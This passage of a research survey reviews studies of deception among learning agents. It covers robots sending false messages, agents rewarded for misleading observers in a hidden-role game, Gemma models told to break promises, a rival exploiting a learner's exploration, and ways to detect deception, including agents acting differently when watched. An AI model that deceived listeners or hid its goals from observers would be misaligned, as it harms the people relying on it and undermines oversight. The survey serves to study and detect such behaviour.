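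Retraining the team removed the selfish robot's advantage. The robot's average return was lower than when it had been silent, although its results varied widely, and the team recovered most of its losses. This supports the claim that listeners can protect themselves if they keep learning. But the two sides learned in turn, so the experiment does not show what happens when a liar and its listeners adapt to each other at the same time.

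To check whether the messages were false, the researchers trained a separate network to reconstruct a cooperative robot's observation from its message. The reconstructions were much less accurate for the selfish robot, and the reconstructed maps did not match the area it had covered. An inaccurate reconstruction alone would not prove lying, because an honest robot using a different code would also cause one. But the frozen partners still used the old code, and their estimates of the covered area became wrong.

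The selfish robot's training ignored the other robots' rewards and gave it no reward for harming them. Lying increased its own reward because the robots competed for the same cells or paths. When Blumenkamp and Prorok gave the robots separate areas, so that they no longer competed, the selfish robot's messages made no difference to performance.

### Changing beliefs in a hidden-role game

Agents can also mislead others through their actions. In *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022) built a game in which four blue agents try to rescue a general, one red agent tries to find and shoot the general, and one green agent harvests trees. Only the red agent can see the others' roles, and the agents have no message channel.

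The researchers rewarded red agents for actions that would make an observer less likely to identify them. They first compute how much an action a should change the observer's belief in the agent's true role:

ρ = π(a | true role) / Σ P(role) π(a | role).

The sum covers all the roles the agent might have, weighted by the observer's current belief in each. The reward is −log ρ. Suppose an observer thinks an agent is equally likely to be red or blue, and the agent does something that red agents do 20% of the time and blue agents 60%. The average is 40%, so for a red agent ρ is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. The observer's belief that the agent is red falls from 50% to 25%, and a red agent earns 1 bit of reward.

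Unlike mutual information, this measure can be negative. This reward encourages an agent to make observers believe something false, whereas an agent that only hides its intentions aims to reveal 0 bits.

A red agent's average reward for deception cannot be positive if observers know how red agents behave and what this one has seen. This is because log ρ, averaged over the agent's actual actions, is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which cannot be negative. But agents in this game see only a few tiles around them, so they can easily misjudge what another agent has seen. For example, a red agent can shoot at the general without revealing its role if the observer does not know the general is there.

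At the end of training, blue agents assigned an average probability of 0.617 to other agents' true roles when they faced red agents trained to deceive, and 0.707 otherwise. The researchers calculate that a blue agent could reach 0.659 just by knowing how many agents have each role. They conclude that deception left blue agents worse informed than if they had observed nothing. That conclusion is uncertain because the 0.617 has a margin of error of 0.08 and each condition had only four training runs.

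Deception helped red agents only a little, raising their average score from −8.71 to −7.21 on a scale from −10 (the general is rescued) to 10 (the general dies). Red agents did not learn to deceive without an extra reward for it. Unexpectedly, green agents became increasingly deceptive with no such reward. The researchers suspect that red agents were pretending to be green, so green agents had to avoid looking green to escape attack by blue.

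### Promises from language models

In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) measured information in messages from language models that they had instructed to deceive. Copies of the Gemma-3-12B model played 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma in pairs. Each player earned 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it earned 5 and the other 0. Players exchanged one non-binding sentence per round, and the program reversed 10% of their chosen actions so that a defection might be an accident. Each player had hidden instructions to be neutral, benevolent or deceptive.

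The researchers computed a conditional form of speaker consistency, the mutual information between a player's message and its own next action, given the previous actions. They write that this quantity should approach zero when an agent is lying. It was 0.50 bits for benevolent players, 0.49 for neutral players and 0.02 for deceptive players.

The deceptive players scored low because their promises varied little with their actions. They promised to cooperate in 89% of the rounds in which they defected and in 75% of those in which they cooperated. They broke 84% of their promises, which implies that they defected in about 82% of rounds. These figures alone give about 0.016 bits of mutual information between promises and actions, close to the reported 0.02.

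A player that always lies can still score high. Suppose a player promised to cooperate whenever it was about to defect, and announced defection whenever it was about to cooperate. If it defected half the time, its messages and actions would share nearly 0.7 bits, more than the honest players' did. But a player that always promised to cooperate and always did so would score 0.

The share of broken promises is a more direct measure. It was 84% for deceptive players, 1.1% for neutral ones and 0% for benevolent ones. The researchers could count broken promises because the meaning of English sentences does not depend on the players. When agents invent their own code, an analyst can judge a message false only by comparing it with how the agents normally use that code.

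The harm to listeners is clearer in a second game. In each round, each of the four players chose either to harvest apples or to clean up the pollution that stopped apples from growing. The table gives the average payoff per round in groups with one deceptive player.

| Other three players | Deceptive player, no messages | Deceptive player, messages | Each other player, no messages | Each other player, messages |
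|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent | 3.76 | 7.13 | 2.14 | 1.38 |
| Neutral | 3.92 | 7.87 | 2.03 | 1.21 |

The channel as a whole harmed the honest players, even over 30 rounds with the same deceiver. Tirapongprasert and colleagues explain that cleaning benefits everyone, so the honest players could not withhold its benefits from the deceiver alone. That explains why the deceiver escaped punishment, but the honest players could still have ignored the messages. Instead, they cleaned in 71–78% of rounds with messages and 62–63% without. The model's weights did not change during play, so players could adapt only by using the history in their prompts. The honest players also sent messages to one another, so muting only the deceiver would show how much of the loss its own messages caused.

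The researchers also tested whether a classifier could detect deception from the model's internal activations. Among rounds where a deceptive player promised to cooperate, the classifier perfectly separated those in which the player planned to defect from those in which it planned to cooperate. A classifier using the model's written reasoning did no better than chance. However, only 25 of the 1,261 rounds involved a plan to cooperate. The activations also came from the point where the model stated its action, so the classifier may have detected the chosen action rather than an intention to deceive.

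### Exploiting a learner's exploration

A rival can mislead a learner without sending it any message. *The Deceptive Bandit Problem* (Tang, Abdelgalil and Poveda, 2026) studies learners that observe only the cost of the action they just took. Such a learner adds a small random step to its action and gradually moves in directions that seem to lower the cost. This works if other agents' movements are unrelated to the random steps, because the effects of those movements then average out.

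Suppose a learner's loss rises by 1 for each unit it adds to its own action and falls by 2 for each unit a rival adds to the rival's action. The learner should lower its action. But if the rival finds out about each of the learner's random steps in time to copy it, an upward step of 0.1 changes the learner's loss by 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1. Raising its action now appears to lower its loss, so the learner raises its action when it should lower it.

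In one dimension, the slope that the learner estimates is, on average,

effect of its own action + c × g × effect of the rival's action,

where g is how strongly the leaked signal tracks the learner's steps and c is how strongly the rival responds to the signal. A small error remains because the steps have a finite size, but the bias that the rival creates does not shrink with smaller steps. The rival does not need a perfect signal. If it intercepts the signal only some of the time, g is just proportionally smaller.

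Tang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the costs, both agents settle near a different equilibrium. The equilibrium moves only if the leaked signal is correlated with the learner's steps and the rival's action affects the learner's cost. For the rival to profit, the learner's action must also affect the rival's cost. In one simulation, two players divided their demand between two resources, and the rival intercepted a noisy signal in 75% of rounds. The learner's use of one resource fell from 0.67 to about 0.48 and of the other from 2.00 to about 1.44, while the rival's cost fell by about 1.15.

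An analyst who looks only for information flowing from deceiver to victim could miss this, because the leak runs in the opposite direction. The amount of leaked information is also not a reliable guide to the harm. One defence is for the learner to reverse its step at random after the leak. With two resources, the leak then reveals the line along which the learner will step but not the direction. The signal and the step still share information, but they are no longer correlated, so the bias disappears. In the simulation, either drawing a new step after the leak or delaying the rival's signal by a round also worked.

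### What counts as deception

Philosophers have traditionally defined deception as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief. That definition does not suit fireflies or simple learning programs, which may have no intentions or beliefs. The philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed an alternative in his book *Signals* (2010). As Fallis and Lewis explain in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, Skyrms calls a signal misleading if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. A misleading signal is deceptive if the sender uses it systematically in a way that benefits the sender and harms the receiver.

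Skyrms illustrates the definition with a game that has three equally likely states. Each cell gives the sender's reward followed by the listener's.

| State | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

The sender wants the listener to choose action 3 in states 1 and 2, and can achieve this by sending the same message in both. The listener then prefers a guaranteed payoff of 8 to an even chance of 10 or 0. If the sender sends a different message in each of the three states, the listener chooses action 1 in state 1 and action 2 in the other two. Both arrangements are equilibria.

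| Sender's code | State and message, in bits | State and action, in bits | Sender's average reward | Listener's average reward | Value to the listener |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merges states 1 and 2 | 0.918 | 0.918 | 10 | 8.67 | +2 |
| Tells all three apart | 1.585 | 0.918 | 4.67 | 10 | +3.33 |

Without messages, the listener would always choose action 2 and earn 6.67. The mutual information between the state and the action is 0.918 bits in both equilibria, although the sender does better in one and the listener in the other.

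Skyrms counts the merged message as deceptive. In state 2, it raises the probability of state 1 from 1/3 to 1/2. The sender earns 10 instead of the 2 it would get if the listener knew the state, and the listener earns 8 instead of 10. Skyrms used the example to argue, against Immanuel Kant, that universal deception can be stable.

Fallis and Lewis object that this idea of a misleading signal is too broad, because ruling out one false state raises the probability of every remaining state, including the other false ones. The merged message also raises the probability of the true state from 1/3 to 1/2, so the listener ends up closer to the truth. Godfrey-Smith agrees that the sender is withholding information rather than deceiving.

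Whether the listener appears to be harmed also depends on the baseline. Skyrms compares the listener's reward with what it would earn if it knew the true state. By that standard, the listener loses 2 whenever it gets the merged message. Compared with ignoring messages, it gains 2 per round on average. Ignoring messages seems the better baseline for detecting harm, since even a silent sender would appear harmful when compared with full knowledge.

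Fallis and Lewis describe a variant in which some messages do make the true state seem less likely to the listener. In state 1, the sender uses message A 7/9 of the time and message B otherwise. In state 2 it does the reverse, and in state 3 it uses message C. If it sends A in state 2, the listener's probability for the true state falls from 1/3 to 2/9. But the listener still chooses action 3 after either A or B, because choosing the action that suits the likelier state would earn only 7.78 on average. Both agents therefore earn the same as with the merged message. The code with misleading messages is nevertheless more informative, since the state and the message share 1.08 bits instead of 0.918.

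Martínez, in *Deception as cooperation*, argues against judging signals one at a time. On this view, the sender and the listener jointly build a channel from states to actions, and each has its own measure of the loss from an error. In Skyrms's game, that loss is (10 − reward)/10. The merged code gives an average loss of 0 for the sender and 0.133 for the listener, while telling the states apart gives 0.533 for the sender and 0 for the listener. A pair could also compromise by merging the states only half the time. Martínez objects that Skyrms's definition can label individual signals manipulative even when the code as a whole respects both agents' interests equally.

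Davis replies in *Comment on “Deception as Cooperation”* that a shared code can still contain signals that deserve to be called deceptive. Davis distinguishes information selected to reflect what matters for a decision from information selected to control someone else's decision. For example, a health agency might advise against masks during a pandemic to save them for doctors. The advice might lead to better actions overall, but it would mislead people who took it as a report on how to avoid infection. One reader responded that such signals work only because most senders use the same code honestly.

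Godfrey-Smith similarly distinguishes uses of a signal that keep a code going from uses that would destroy it if they became common. A monkey that gives a false alarm to keep a rival away relies on the genuine alarms that make others respond. The coin sender that lies in 20% of rounds relies on its truthful messages in the same way, since the listener would stop trusting it if it lied more often than it told the truth. But in Skyrms's game, the merged message has no separate honest use for the sender to exploit.

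When reading the measures, it seems most useful to distinguish the value of the whole code to the listener from the value of particular messages. This distinction is compatible with Martínez's point. In the coin game with occasional lies, the whole code has a value of +0.3 to the listener, while the lies have a value of −0.5. An analyst who reports only one figure will miss either the benefit of the code or the harm of the lies.

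The definition is harder to apply once listeners expect the deception. Some predatory fireflies copy the mating signal of another species to attract prey. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* asks whether the signal is still deceptive if prey have adapted to it and it no longer makes a mate seem more likely than a predator. In *Animal deception and the content of signals*, Fallis and Lewis later proposed a new account of what signals mean, so that mimicry would still count as deception. *Deception as mimicry* argues that existing game-theoretic approaches do not define deception adequately. In the coin game, the corresponding case is a sender that lies half the time. It no longer misleads an informed listener, but the listener loses the 0.5 per round that an honest channel would add.

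### Measurements that would indicate deception

A sender that lies and one that makes honest mistakes can have the same scores. The lying sender sends false messages in the 20% of rounds where it profits from a wrong guess, while a faulty sender errs at random in 20% of rounds. Over all rounds, both transmit 0.278 bits, influence the listener equally and have a value of +0.3. They differ in when their false messages occur. The mutual information between whether a message is false and whether the sender profits from a wrong guess is 0.722 bits for the liar and 0 for the faulty sender.

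Evidence of deception would be strong if an analyst found all of the following:

1. Changing the message changes what the listener does, while its observation and memory stay fixed.
2. In a group of rounds that the analyst defined in advance, the listener would earn more by ignoring the messages.
3. In those rounds, the sender earns more than it would by sending the message that normally goes with the true state.
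4. The harmful messages depend on what the sender has observed.
5. They become less common when the experimenter removes the sender's incentive and trains it again.

The analyst must define the group of rounds in advance because any set chosen for the listener's losses will make the messages look harmful, even if the sender only made mistakes. The sender's incentive is a suitable basis for the grouping. If the sender profits from wrong guesses in every round, the analyst cannot compare rounds by incentive and has to change the rewards instead. Blumenkamp and Prorok's experiment with separate areas is close to such a test.

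These checks concern messages. To detect the kind of deception that Tang and colleagues describe, the analyst would have to test whether a rival's actions correlate with the learner's random steps in the same round.

Agents may also behave differently when someone is watching. Young (2025), in *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion*, proposes comparing the mutual information between an agent's goal and its behaviour with and without observation. Lower information under observation would suggest that the agent is hiding its goal. An agent that had learned the wrong goal would score the same in both conditions. Young illustrates the idea with a thought experiment about two robot gardeners but does not test it on trained agents. The comparison requires the analyst to know the agent's real goal and to record its behaviour when it believes nobody is watching.
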